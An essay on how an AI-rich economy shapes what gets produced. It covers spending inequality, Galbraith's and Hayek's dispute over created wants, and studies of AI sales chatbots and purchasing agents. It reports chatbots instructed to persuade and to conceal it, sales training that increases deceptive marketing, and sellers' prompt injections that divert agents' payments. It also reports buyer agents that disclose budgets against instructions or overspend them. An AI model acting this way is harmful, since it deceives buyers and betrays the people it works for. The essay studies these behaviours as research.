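A larger economy can leave people with less to eat even if nobody wants them to go hungry. Suppose owners spend 10% of their income on food and everyone else spends 50%. Total income rises from 100 to 1,000, while the non-owners' share of it falls from 60% to 5%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Non-owners' income | 60 | 50 |
| Non-owners' spending on food | 30 | 25 |
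| Owners' income | 40 | 950 |
| Owners' spending on food | 4 | 95 |

Total spending on food has risen from 34 to 120, so farmers are doing very well. But non-owners' share of that spending has fallen from nearly nine tenths to about a fifth, so farmers have good reason to switch from potatoes to expensive beef.

How much non-owners actually eat depends on the price of food. If it was 1 before the boom, they could buy 30 units. Afterwards they have 25 to spend:

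| What happens to food | Price | Units non-owners can buy |
|---|---|---|
| The price stays the same | 1.00 | 25 |
| The price falls by a sixth | 0.83 | 30 |
| The price falls by half | 0.50 | 50 |
| Farms can't produce more, and owners spend 95 | 3.53 | 7 |
| Farms can't produce more, and owners spend only 8 | 0.97 | 26 |

A price drop of a sixth is enough to reverse the loss, which seems modest for technology that has made the economy ten times larger. With cheap robots on farms, the price could easily fall by half or more, and non-owners would then eat better than before on a smaller income.

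The fourth row shows what happens if land or water limits the harvest. Owners outbid everyone else and take 27 units, up from 4. They could feed much of that to cattle rather than eat it all as bread. Appetites are more realistic in the last row, since people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. Satiated owners leave most of the food for others, but they may still want the land for something else, as in Kulveit and colleagues' example of data centres that compete with farms.

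In this example, the non-owners' income would return to 60 if their share were 6% instead of 5%, or if they kept their 5% and the economy grew by another fifth.

Something like the fourth row happened in the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between two and three million people. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. War spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, rice prices rose sharply, and farm labourers' wages lagged far behind. Some historians think the harvest was worse than Sen's figures suggest. Even so, it is hard to explain which people died without considering whether they could afford food.

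### How unequal spending is today

If every penny carries a vote, as Fetter put it, some Americans already have many more votes than others. Moody's Analytics estimated in early 2025 that the top tenth of earners did about half of all consumer spending, up from about 36% three decades earlier. That would mean a household in the top tenth spends about nine times as much as the average household below it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which asks households what they buy, puts the same group's share at roughly a quarter, which would mean about three times as much.

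Moody's infers each group's spending by subtracting its estimated saving from its estimated income, using the Federal Reserve's data on income and wealth. This covers the rich better than an ordinary survey does, because the Federal Reserve makes a special effort to interview wealthy families. But any error in estimated saving causes an equal error in estimated spending. If a household earns \$1 million and saves \$700,000, but its saving is estimated at \$600,000, its spending appears to be \$400,000 instead of \$300,000. Saving by the rich is hard to measure, partly because of the same problems with capital gains and retained profits that make studies of their saving rates disagree.

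The survey, by contrast, may understate the share of spending that comes from the rich. Very rich people are less likely to take part, and people in general forget or understate what they buy, so the survey's total falls well short of the national accounts. If the rich account for most of the missing spending, their true share is higher than a quarter.

The rich's share of consumer spending also depends on what counts as spending. The national accounts include medical care that Medicare, Medicaid and employers pay for. This care is spread much more evenly than restaurant meals, so counting it lowers the rich's share.

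For the top fifth of earners, Chen gives a range of 47% to 65% of spending, with a central estimate of 59%, and credits Moody's and the news site Axios. The survey's figure is just under 40%. Chen's central estimate doesn't fit well with the newer Moody's figure for the top tenth. If the top tenth does half the spending and the top fifth does 59%, the households in between do only 9%, less than the 10% that an average tenth of the population would, even though they earn well above the average. It's probably safest to say that the top tenth does between a quarter and a half of the spending. Both figures are far below the 95% of income that owners receive in the example above.

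### If all income comes from capital

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation could take us much closer to that example. Their title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which Thomas Piketty argued that inequality keeps growing unless wars or governments reduce it. Most economists thought Piketty was wrong about the past, and Trammell and Patel largely agree, but they think he could be right about the future.

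The usual objection to Piketty is that accumulation by the rich also raises workers' incomes, which limits inequality, because extra machines add little without extra workers. In a workshop with ten carpenters, the return on tools falls as owners buy more of them, and employers bid up the carpenters' wages. But if robots can do carpentry, an owner can buy another set of tools and a robot to use it, so the return need not fall and wages need not rise.

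Income would then be about as unequal as wealth, which is much more concentrated than wages. The poorer half of American households owns about 2.5% of household wealth and the richest 1% owns around 30%, according to the Federal Reserve. Much of what the poorer half owns is homes and cars, which don't provide income to spend.

Trammell and Patel expect several things to widen the gap further. Many of the most valuable AI companies have stayed private for years, so wealthy investors could buy in when ordinary savers couldn't. Poor countries have often caught up by offering cheap labour to foreign firms, and they would lose that advantage. When nobody can get rich by working, fortunes will come mostly from what people already own or inherit, and charitable trusts that last indefinitely will hold more of that wealth. They propose taxing capital, if possible in all countries at once, since owners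 could otherwise move it to tax havens.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, objected in *AI and the Human Condition* (2026) that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, and it hardly matters who owns the robots. He thought this world sounded wonderful but found it implausible because he doubted that such capable AI would stay under human control and respect today's property laws. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point about control in *Dos Capital* (2026).

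The point about control is a good one, and it makes the outlook worse for people without property, who would depend on something even less certain than the owners' spending. Thompson's point about abundance overlooks that abundance makes it very cheap to provide for others but doesn't give them money to buy what they need. Robots that could feed everyone will do so only if somebody pays or their owner chooses to. The same is true of the automatons on the king's island, which could presumably bake for ten million people.

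Thompson also argues that people will keep wanting things from other people. Imas makes the same argument in more detail in his interview with Patel and Trammell. He uses the term "relational sector" for work whose value depends partly on a human's involvement, and he is thinking of doctors more than ballerinas. AI might handle the paperwork and the diagnosis, while patients still pay extra to hear the result from a person.

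Imas's evidence includes an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they bid much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, they bid much less for the human print, but their bids for the AI print didn't change. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection to the artist, which weakens when there are 500 copies.

If owners feel this way too, their spending could give other people an income again. Suppose the owners in the food example spend 95 of their 950 on human services. If the doctors and musicians they pay spend half of their income on one another's services and half on machine-made goods, their income will total 190, nearly four times the 50 that non-owners had.

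Patel worries that money keeps flowing out of the human economy, because singers buy machine-made goods but the machines' suppliers have no use for singers. The human economy therefore needs owners to keep putting money in, and Trammell expects them to put in a shrinking share. People have kept inventing more things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has stayed negligible, though a Mongolian in 1400 might have predicted that people with enough horses, yogurt and yurts would spend the rest on singers.

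He doesn't think this is certain. If people tire of machine-made goods quickly enough, the goods become so cheap that most spending goes to humans, even in a world with trillions of robots. Computing has followed this pattern for decades. The number of transistors has grown enormously while spending on computing has become a smaller share of the economy. But Patel notes that renting an Nvidia H100, a chip used for AI, now costs more than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out since. So buyers may have stopped tiring of extra computing at about the time AI made it useful for more things.

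### What very rich people buy

The very rich already buy a lot of human services. In the interview, Patel mentions Mark Zuckerberg's martial arts instructors and the dancers he hired for his wife's birthday. But one person has time for only so many instructors, so the rest of a large fortune has to go into something that isn't limited by the owner's time, such as companies, land, charity or a project.

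Rich people's projects can absorb almost any amount of money. Elon Musk talks about building mass drivers on the moon, machines that would launch cargo from its surface without rockets. Jeff Bezos said in 2017 that he was selling about \$1 billion of Amazon shares a year to pay for his rocket company, Blue Origin. He is also paying for a clock inside a mountain in Texas that should run for 10,000 years. Today these projects employ thousands of engineers, so some of the money reaches people who spend it on ordinary things. Patel doubts that Musk minds whether his future engineers are human. If they aren't, a moon base could use as much steel and energy as a city without anyone earning a wage from it.

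A market produces what people can pay for, which may not be what most people want. If one man can pay for a moon base and a million families can't pay for kitchens, the moon base goes ahead, whatever the families want. One could still defend all this as production for human wants, since Musk and Bezos are people and plenty of others would be thrilled to see a moon base. There is also no neutral way to rank a moon base against a million kitchens.

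Poor people's wants can still shape production when rich people care about them and pay to meet them through philanthropy. In 2001, after a campaign by Médecins Sans Frontières and others, the drug company Aventis agreed to resume making eflornithine and donate it to patients with sleeping sickness. Bill Gates has promised to give away nearly all his wealth by 2045, much of it to improve health in poor countries.

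In a rich enough economy this would cost very little. The owners in the food example could restore everyone else's income to 60 by giving away 10 of their 950, or about 1%. Americans already give about 2% of GDP to charity, but most of that goes to churches, universities, hospitals and other causes the donors care about, and relatively little goes to poor people as money. Giving has also stayed near 2% of GDP for decades while the country has become much richer, so there is little reason to expect generosity to grow faster than wealth.

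A family given cash can order whatever it likes, and firms will compete to supply it, but a family given a food parcel gets what the donor chose. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 2,500 libraries. When the researcher Margaret Byington studied Homestead, a Pennsylvania town where many of his steelworkers lived, she met men who worked twelve hours a day and had no time to read. They would rather he had not cut their wages, so that they could have spent the money themselves.

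## How sellers shape what buyers want

Families with money can choose what to buy, but sellers work hard to influence what they want. If a bakery could make people want whatever it baked, their spending would still determine how many cakes it made, so the direction claim would still be true. The claim would be less reassuring, though, because the bakery would have partly created the demand it was meeting.

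### Galbraith's demons

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Anyone would applaud the effort to find him these goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

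Galbraith thought rich societies were in this position, because production creates wants as well as satisfying them. People come to want what their neighbours enjoy and what producers advertise. He called this the dependence effect. Suppose a family wants ten things and can afford eight. Twenty years later it has sixteen, but neighbours and advertisers have taught it to want eighteen, so it still lacks two. Galbraith concluded that we can't assume the family is better off, and that its new wants are a poor argument for producing more.

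According to Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, Galbraith thought there was a good case for satisfying even frivolous, bizarre or immoral wants, provided that production hadn't created them. He also exempted hunger, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. His argument therefore applies mainly to people who already have plenty.

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist, replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought only the wants for food, shelter and sex were probably innate. But he denied that learned wants are unimportant. Nobody wanted to read novels before there were any, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature. Hayek wrote that Galbraith's reasoning would make literature and every other art worthless.

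Hayek also denied that any producer can determine what people want. Producers all try, but each one's success depends on what its rivals do and on what the buyer's friends enjoy. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could determine what consumers want.

Hayek is right that the origin of a want doesn't show how much it matters. Someone who learned to love Jane Austen at school and someone who learned to smoke from friends both got their wants from other people, but the reader is probably glad and the smoker may not be. A weaker form of Galbraith's argument still holds. The more a sale depends on the seller's efforts to create the want, the weaker it is as evidence that production serves the buyer. How much sales depend on those efforts is an empirical question.

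### Three ways to sell a cake

Suppose a customer buys a cake whenever the value he expects from it, $\hat v$, is higher than its price, $p$. What he gains is $v - p$, where $v$ is the value the cake turns out to have for him. A baker who charges \$5 can persuade a customer who expects only \$4 of value in several ways:

| What the baker does | Expected value afterwards | Actual value | Customer's gain |
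|---|---|---|---|
| Informs him that the cake contains no nuts, which he can't eat | \$7 | \$7 | +\$2 |
| Changes his preference, with free samples until he likes marzipan | \$7 | \$7 by his new tastes, \$4 by his old ones | +\$2 or −\$1 |
| Exploits a lapse of judgement, with a fake countdown that rushes him | \$7 | \$4 | −\$1 |

The baker receives \$5 in every case, orders the same flour for the next cake, and adds the same amount to GDP.

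Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. A purchase shows that $\hat v$ was higher than $p$. To conclude that the buyer is better off, we also have to assume that he knew what he was buying and judged it sensibly. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that American gym members with a monthly fee of over \$70 went about four times a month. They paid more than \$17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them \$10 a visit. They had presumably expected to go more often, but they might have been paying for the motivation, and we can't tell which from their purchases alone.

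Changed preferences are even harder to assess. The customer who now likes marzipan is better off judged by his new tastes and worse off judged by his old ones, and we cannot tell from his purchases which tastes should count.

### What ordinary advertising achieves

Large studies find that most advertising has little effect on sales. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman studied 288 brands of packaged goods by comparing neighbouring American television markets. Doubling advertising would raise the median brand's sales by only about 1%. For more than 80% of brands, the last dollar spent on advertising lost money.

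As an experiment, the online marketplace eBay stopped buying Google search ads in about 30% of American regions. Sales there hardly changed, as Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported in 2015. The ads brought in new and infrequent buyers, but regular customers found eBay without them. We would expect this pattern if the ads worked mostly by informing people.

AI-written advertising didn't do noticeably better than staff-written advertising in an early test. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports on experiments at a large online retailer, which sent push messages to 13.7 million people in December 2023. One group got messages from a stock of about 2,000 written by staff, while AI wrote nearly 2.7 million different messages for some of the other group. The extra variety had no detectable effect on sales, but the test could have missed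 a small one because only 40% of the second group received AI messages and the data cover a single day.

These results favour Hayek, because a producer who can barely increase his own sales can't be determining what people want. But they measure only what one firm gains by advertising more, or differently, to people who have seen advertisements all their lives. The effect of all advertising together on people's wants matters more for Galbraith's argument. One car maker's advertisements might barely increase its sales even if a century of car advertising has changed how people want to live.

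### A chatbot with books to sell

A chatbot can answer a buyer's doubts, which a television commercial can't. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The experimenters secretly chose a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading AI models. If people had ignored the promotion, about 20% of them would have picked a sponsored book:

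| | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same as the third row, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average across people. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

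Replacing the search page with the chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference, and a sponsored book became about six times as likely to be picked as any other. The drop with labels and a warning was too small to rule out chance. The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly and described the other books flatly or with warnings. Their treatment of the other books was the best predictor of success.

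Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the book they had picked by offering them \$1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. When the experimenters then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep it. Salvi and colleagues take the result as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people.

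The test is rather weak evidence of that. The average book in the catalogue cost \$7.40, yet most people preferred \$1, so they can't have cared much about any of them. Someone who hardly minds which book he gets is easy to steer and loses little by being steered. People might resist more, or lose more, if they were spending their own money on a sofa or a pension. The participants also had to pick one book, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice, but not that it can make people want more books.

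Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The companies may not instruct their models to persuade as hard as those in the experiment did. Buyers may also have a simple defence, since the same paper reports that a short request for a table defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

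### Persuading people to give money away

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional fundraisers. Each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they had a text conversation with an AI model, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or, in the control group, with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

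The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but it may not have raised donations by informing people. The same research group's experiments on political opinions suggest that the number of claims matters more than whether they are true. In those experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited it to the speed and message length of human debaters, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached champion debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which were false.

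A buyer in a shop can't check 37 claims either. If the seller's claims are false, the buyer expects more value than he will get, and he may leave the conversation feeling well informed.

The donations were small and came from money people had only just received. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople might do better than the people they tested, and that in-person conversations might go differently.

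### A seller that learns from every sale

A television commercial reaches millions of people with the same message. A shop assistant can adapt to each customer, but talks to only a few dozen a day and can't easily pass on what she learns. A single AI system could talk to millions of people and adapt to each one, and the firm that runs it could train it on the outcome of every conversation.

Some shops have used such systems where they would otherwise have offered no service. In another experiment that Fang and colleagues studied, about 44,600 customers asked a question before buying. A third received an automatic message that no help was available, and an AI chatbot answered the others. Sales were 16.3% higher with the chatbot, mainly because more people bought something. Returns and ratings were no worse, which suggests that the chatbot didn't simply talk people into bad purchases. Fang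 and colleagues could not separate the effect of better information from that of persuasion.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much larger trial of Javo, a sales chatbot trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of the training compared pairs of replies at similar points in a conversation and taught the model to favor replies like those that came before a booking or a sign of interest over those that came before the customer stalled or left. On 100 websites, people who chatted with Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or become a sales lead than those who chatted with a general-purpose model. On 20 sites with human sales staff, Javo did about as well as the staff, at 6 cents a conversation instead of \$3.40.

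These figures call for caution, because Tannenbaum runs the company that operates Javo, did not register the trial in advance, and reports no independent review of the statistics. Javo reportedly raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot and by 16.9% compared with the general-purpose model. Together these results imply that the general-purpose model cut revenue by about 6%, which is odd because the older chatbot in Fang's study raised it.

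The difference in cost is easier to believe than any difference in skill, and it may matter more. If about 11% of conversations produce a sale or a lead, each sale or lead costs about \$30 with human chat and about 50 cents with AI chat. A shop using AI can then afford to give a customer buying a box of tea as much attention as one buying a sofa.

Training on sales can also reward deception. In the terms of the cake example, a sale shows that $\hat v$ was higher than $p$, but not whether $v$ was. The training therefore rewards the fake countdown as much as the useful fact, unless the firm also counts returns and complaints or forbids certain tactics. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tuned models to compete for customers in a simulation. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. No real customers took part,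 so the size of the effect may differ in real markets.

Hayek argued that no one producer can determine people's wants, because rival sellers and the example of friends also influence them. Rivals will have AI sellers too, and a buyer's own software may compare their offers, though it can make mistakes. Friends would be a weaker check if the same system had also advised them.

### Whether the wants last

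The dependence effect concerns wants that persist, and the experiments offer little support for it. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the donors another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. The AI's effect on political opinions lasted slightly better. It had moved opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points remained after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

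A seller may not need a lasting effect if it can talk to the buyer again next week. Repeated conversations could renew a want until it became a habit, or they could make people suspicious. The book experiment covered one shopping session, and the fundraising experiment allowed one conversation per person. Higher sales at an online shop may also reflect purchases that people would otherwise have made elsewhere or later.

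None of these studies tested Galbraith's claim directly. To do that, researchers would have to let a selling system talk to the same people for a year or more, compare their wants with those of a similar group that never used it, and ask whether people were glad to have their new wants.

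## How AI purchasing agents choose, and what experiments found

When a family leaves its shopping to an AI purchasing agent, a seller has to get the agent, rather than the family, to choose its product. The agent may choose for reasons the family wouldn't share.

Suppose the family's washing machine breaks, and a parent types, "Find us a good washing machine for under \$700." They live in a flat with thin walls and a narrow hallway, and they would happily pay \$50 more for a quiet machine.

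### From the broken machine to the new one

The instruction already leaves out the walls and the hallway. In a shop, seeing how wide some machines are might have reminded the parent of the hallway. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, the agents relied on interviews that lasted less than ten minutes, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

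The agent next has to work out what the family didn't mention. Past purchases might show that they buy cheap appliances, but not that they regretted the last one. The agent could also ask, but if it asks about colour and never about noise, it can steer them towards a loud machine without telling them anything false. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) treats the choice of questions as an opening for commercial influence, and tests it with simulated shoppers.

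When the agent then searches, the best machine may not appear in the results if the query omits "quiet" or a shop's page doesn't list the noise level. To rank the machines it finds, the agent has to weigh price against ratings, size and noise. The family would pay \$50 more for a quiet machine, but an agent without this information will use whatever trade-off it learned in training.

If the agent can negotiate, it may tell the seller about the \$700, and the seller then has little reason to ask for less. By the payment step, the family's wishes may have been reduced to a product category and a spending limit.

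Finally, the family can return the washing machine if it is too loud, but that is a lot of trouble, so they may put up with the noise. The agent and the seller will then both count the purchase as a success. Even if the family sends it back, the reason recorded on the form may only be "unsuitable".

### What the family has signed

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records consent in documents called mandates, which are cryptographically signed so that any later change can be detected. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) describes three of them. The intent mandate contains the user's instructions to the agent, the cart mandate contains the merchant's offer and the user's approval of it, and the payment mandate passes the authorisation to whoever handles the payment. The published specification now uses a Checkout Mandate for the purchase and a linked Payment Mandate for the money, with a receipt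 for each.

If the parent is still at the screen, she sees the purchase before she signs. As the payments company Eco explains, an ordinary interface without AI shows her the mandate, so she doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of it. If she has gone to work, the agent puts together a purchase that seems to fit the task and falls within the limits of a mandate she signed earlier. A loud machine for \$690 would fit a mandate for "a washing machine, up to \$700".

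Other systems record consent differently. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol passes on a card credential with restrictions on its use. According to the FIDO Alliance, Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent combines the buyer's verified identity, instructions and resulting transaction in one record, and requires a biometric step before the agent can buy.

These records should help in a dispute over whether the parent authorised the payment, but they are much less useful if she says she wanted a different machine. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that signed mandates don't show whether the cart matched the person's request, and that they work only where a merchant has adopted them. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for checkouts between agents and businesses, the stated purpose of the checkout mandate is to protect the business and that of the payment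 mandate is to protect the funds, so neither is meant to protect the family's preference for a quiet machine.

AP2 can also settle payments through x402, the token system that Coinbase launched. *Signed but Unbound* notes that the token then enforces only the fields the wallet signed, such as the amount and the recipient, regardless of what the mandate says about the goods.

A seller can also use prompt injection to interfere before anyone signs. This means hiding text in a web page and wording it as an instruction to the agent. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) cites a security test of AP2 in which such text could change the agent's reasoning and the mandate it drew up, while the signatures and the payment still worked correctly.

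### A mock shop with eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built an online shop to find out what agents respond to. Each page showed eight products of the same kind, such as toothpastes or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent had to choose one that would suit a typical person. The researchers shuffled the products, added labels at random, and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews to measure the effect of each change separately.

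Position mattered a lot. Their estimates imply these choices if all eight products were identical, in which case an agent without a position bias would pick each one 12.5% of the time:

| | Most favoured position | Least favoured position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% (top row, second column) | 3% (bottom row, first column) |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% (top row, first column) | 4% (bottom row, any other column) |
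| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% (top row, third column) | 6% (bottom row, second column) |

Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. The bias also remained when they read a plain list of product data instead of a web page, so it doesn't come from how they process images.

Labels and prices mattered too. The next table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last row follows from the price effects that Allouah and colleagues estimated:

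| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price higher by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

The agents sensibly prefer cheaper and better-rated products, and they respond to price much as human shoppers do. An endorsement from the shop might also contain real information about quality. But a product's position on the page is little guide to whether it would suit the buyer, and for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price.

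The agents also made plain mistakes. When products differed only in price and one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. The agents did much better when the differences were larger.

Sellers can take advantage of such habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. In three quarters of cases this made no significant difference, but one mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's choices rose by 21.8 percentage points.

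The mock shop had no separate product pages, and the study included no human shoppers for comparison. Page position and endorsements influence people too, so the results don't show that agents choose worse than the people they replace.

### The first acceptable offer

An agent doesn't have to pick from a page, since it can also write to businesses and ask for offers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers wanted things like a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with live music. They gained nothing from a purchase that missed any requirement, so a customer's utility was

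$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $V$ is the value of getting everything they asked for, $F$ is 1 if they got it and 0 if they didn't, and $P$ is the price. Bansal and colleagues set $V$ at twice the average price. A customer who pays \$10 for an \$11 dish therefore gains \$12 if the restaurant has live music and loses \$10 if it doesn't.

The agents were strongly biased towards whichever offer came first. They accepted it between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never accepted the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, and even then it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Yet the better models showed hardly any preference for businesses at the top of the search results. The agents seem to have stopped looking once they had an acceptable offer. This does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but the buyer loses out if a better one is on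 its way. A restaurant might therefore gain more by replying faster than by improving its food.

This habit may also explain why customers gained less when their agents had more search results to choose from. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that with more results, agents contact more unsuitable businesses, and are then more likely to receive a poor offer early and accept it.

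The researchers also let businesses cheat with fake awards and reviews, scare stories about competitors, and prompt injections. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they did work on GPT-4o and two small open models, and prompt injections often diverted all of those models' payments to the cheating business.

### Haggling on someone's behalf

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents received the list price, but only the seller's agent received the wholesale cost, and only the buyer's agent received the buyer's budget.

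Weaker agents got worse deals. When buying from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest sellers, three weaker models paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than DeepSeek-R1 itself did as a buyer. When DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer, the weaker sellers' prices were 7% to 14% lower. The average deal was worth about \$1.4 million, so expensive property dominates these percentages, and they may not apply to cheaper goods such as washing machines.

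The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When the seller was GPT-3.5, the weakest seller, changing the buyer's model changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points. When the buyer was GPT-3.5, changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. If this holds more widely, a shop gains more from paying for a better agent than a family does.

Agents also bargained less when they had more to spend, and their discounts were nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. Some paid more than the list price. Typically the seller asked how much the buyer could afford, the buyer's agent answered despite instructions not to, and the seller raised its price to match. The family's agent could pay \$650 this way for a machine listed at \$600. Agents sometimes exceeded their budgets as well, in 11.8% of cases for the small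 model Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2% for GPT-4.1. This happened only when the budget was below the list price, so the people at risk were those with less to spend.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment had no real buyers or sellers who could say whether they were happy with the deals. In Project Deal, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude sell their belongings and buy things from their colleagues, with \$100 each to spend and no chance to intervene. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had the strong model Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one run, an all-Opus one, was binding, and in it the agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000.

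In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got \$2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid \$2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences were over 10% of the average price, which was about \$20. The same buyer paid \$65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and \$38 when Haiku did.

People hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a gap that could easily be chance.

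With only 28 people, the test could also have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Some participants may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. But they saw the results of all four runs before ranking them, while an ordinary customer sees only the deal her own agent made. She would find it harder to tell that a better agent would have paid less.

Telling agents to bargain hard didn't help either. Buyers who did so paid no less than others, and sellers who did so got no more once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. One participant told her agent to buy itself a present for under \$5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. She supplied the money and gave permission, so this only slightly resembles an AI system buying on its own account.

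### Which faults remain in 2026

Project Deal used newer models than Zhu and colleagues did and also found that weaker agents get worse deals. Other recent experiments find that the order and wording of offers still affect agents' choices, though few test the most advanced models.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the monetary value of sentences that sellers add to their listings. They showed agents two equivalent products, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. Six of the variations they tested looked equally effective at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of trials, but their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price. On \$100 headphones, the most effective one let the seller charge about \$21 more.

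A claim that experts recommend a product might be useful information if it is true. The agents' response to wording is harder to defend. Saying "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" produced one of the largest premiums, although the two statements mean the same thing. The models also chose the first option more often than the second. Buecheler and colleagues ran their full set of tests only on GPT-4o, an older model, so the exact premiums may not apply to newer ones.

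*Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models, including the more recent GPT-5.4-mini, choose software tools. Given two neutral listings, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek picked the first in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude picked it in 21%. For one small model, this bias disappeared when the listings stated a limit that left only one tool able to do the job. So position may matter most when the agent has no better reason to choose, as with two similar washing machines. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that agents searching the web also favour some sources, even when the items meet the request equally well.

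Nobody appears to have repeated Microsoft's test of first offers with 2026 models. Some evidence suggests that training can reduce the problem, though it comes from a selling agent. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller focused on the buyer with the highest opening bid, \$10.50, and never found out that another could pay up to \$40.11. After training, the model tested all the buyers before it settled on one.

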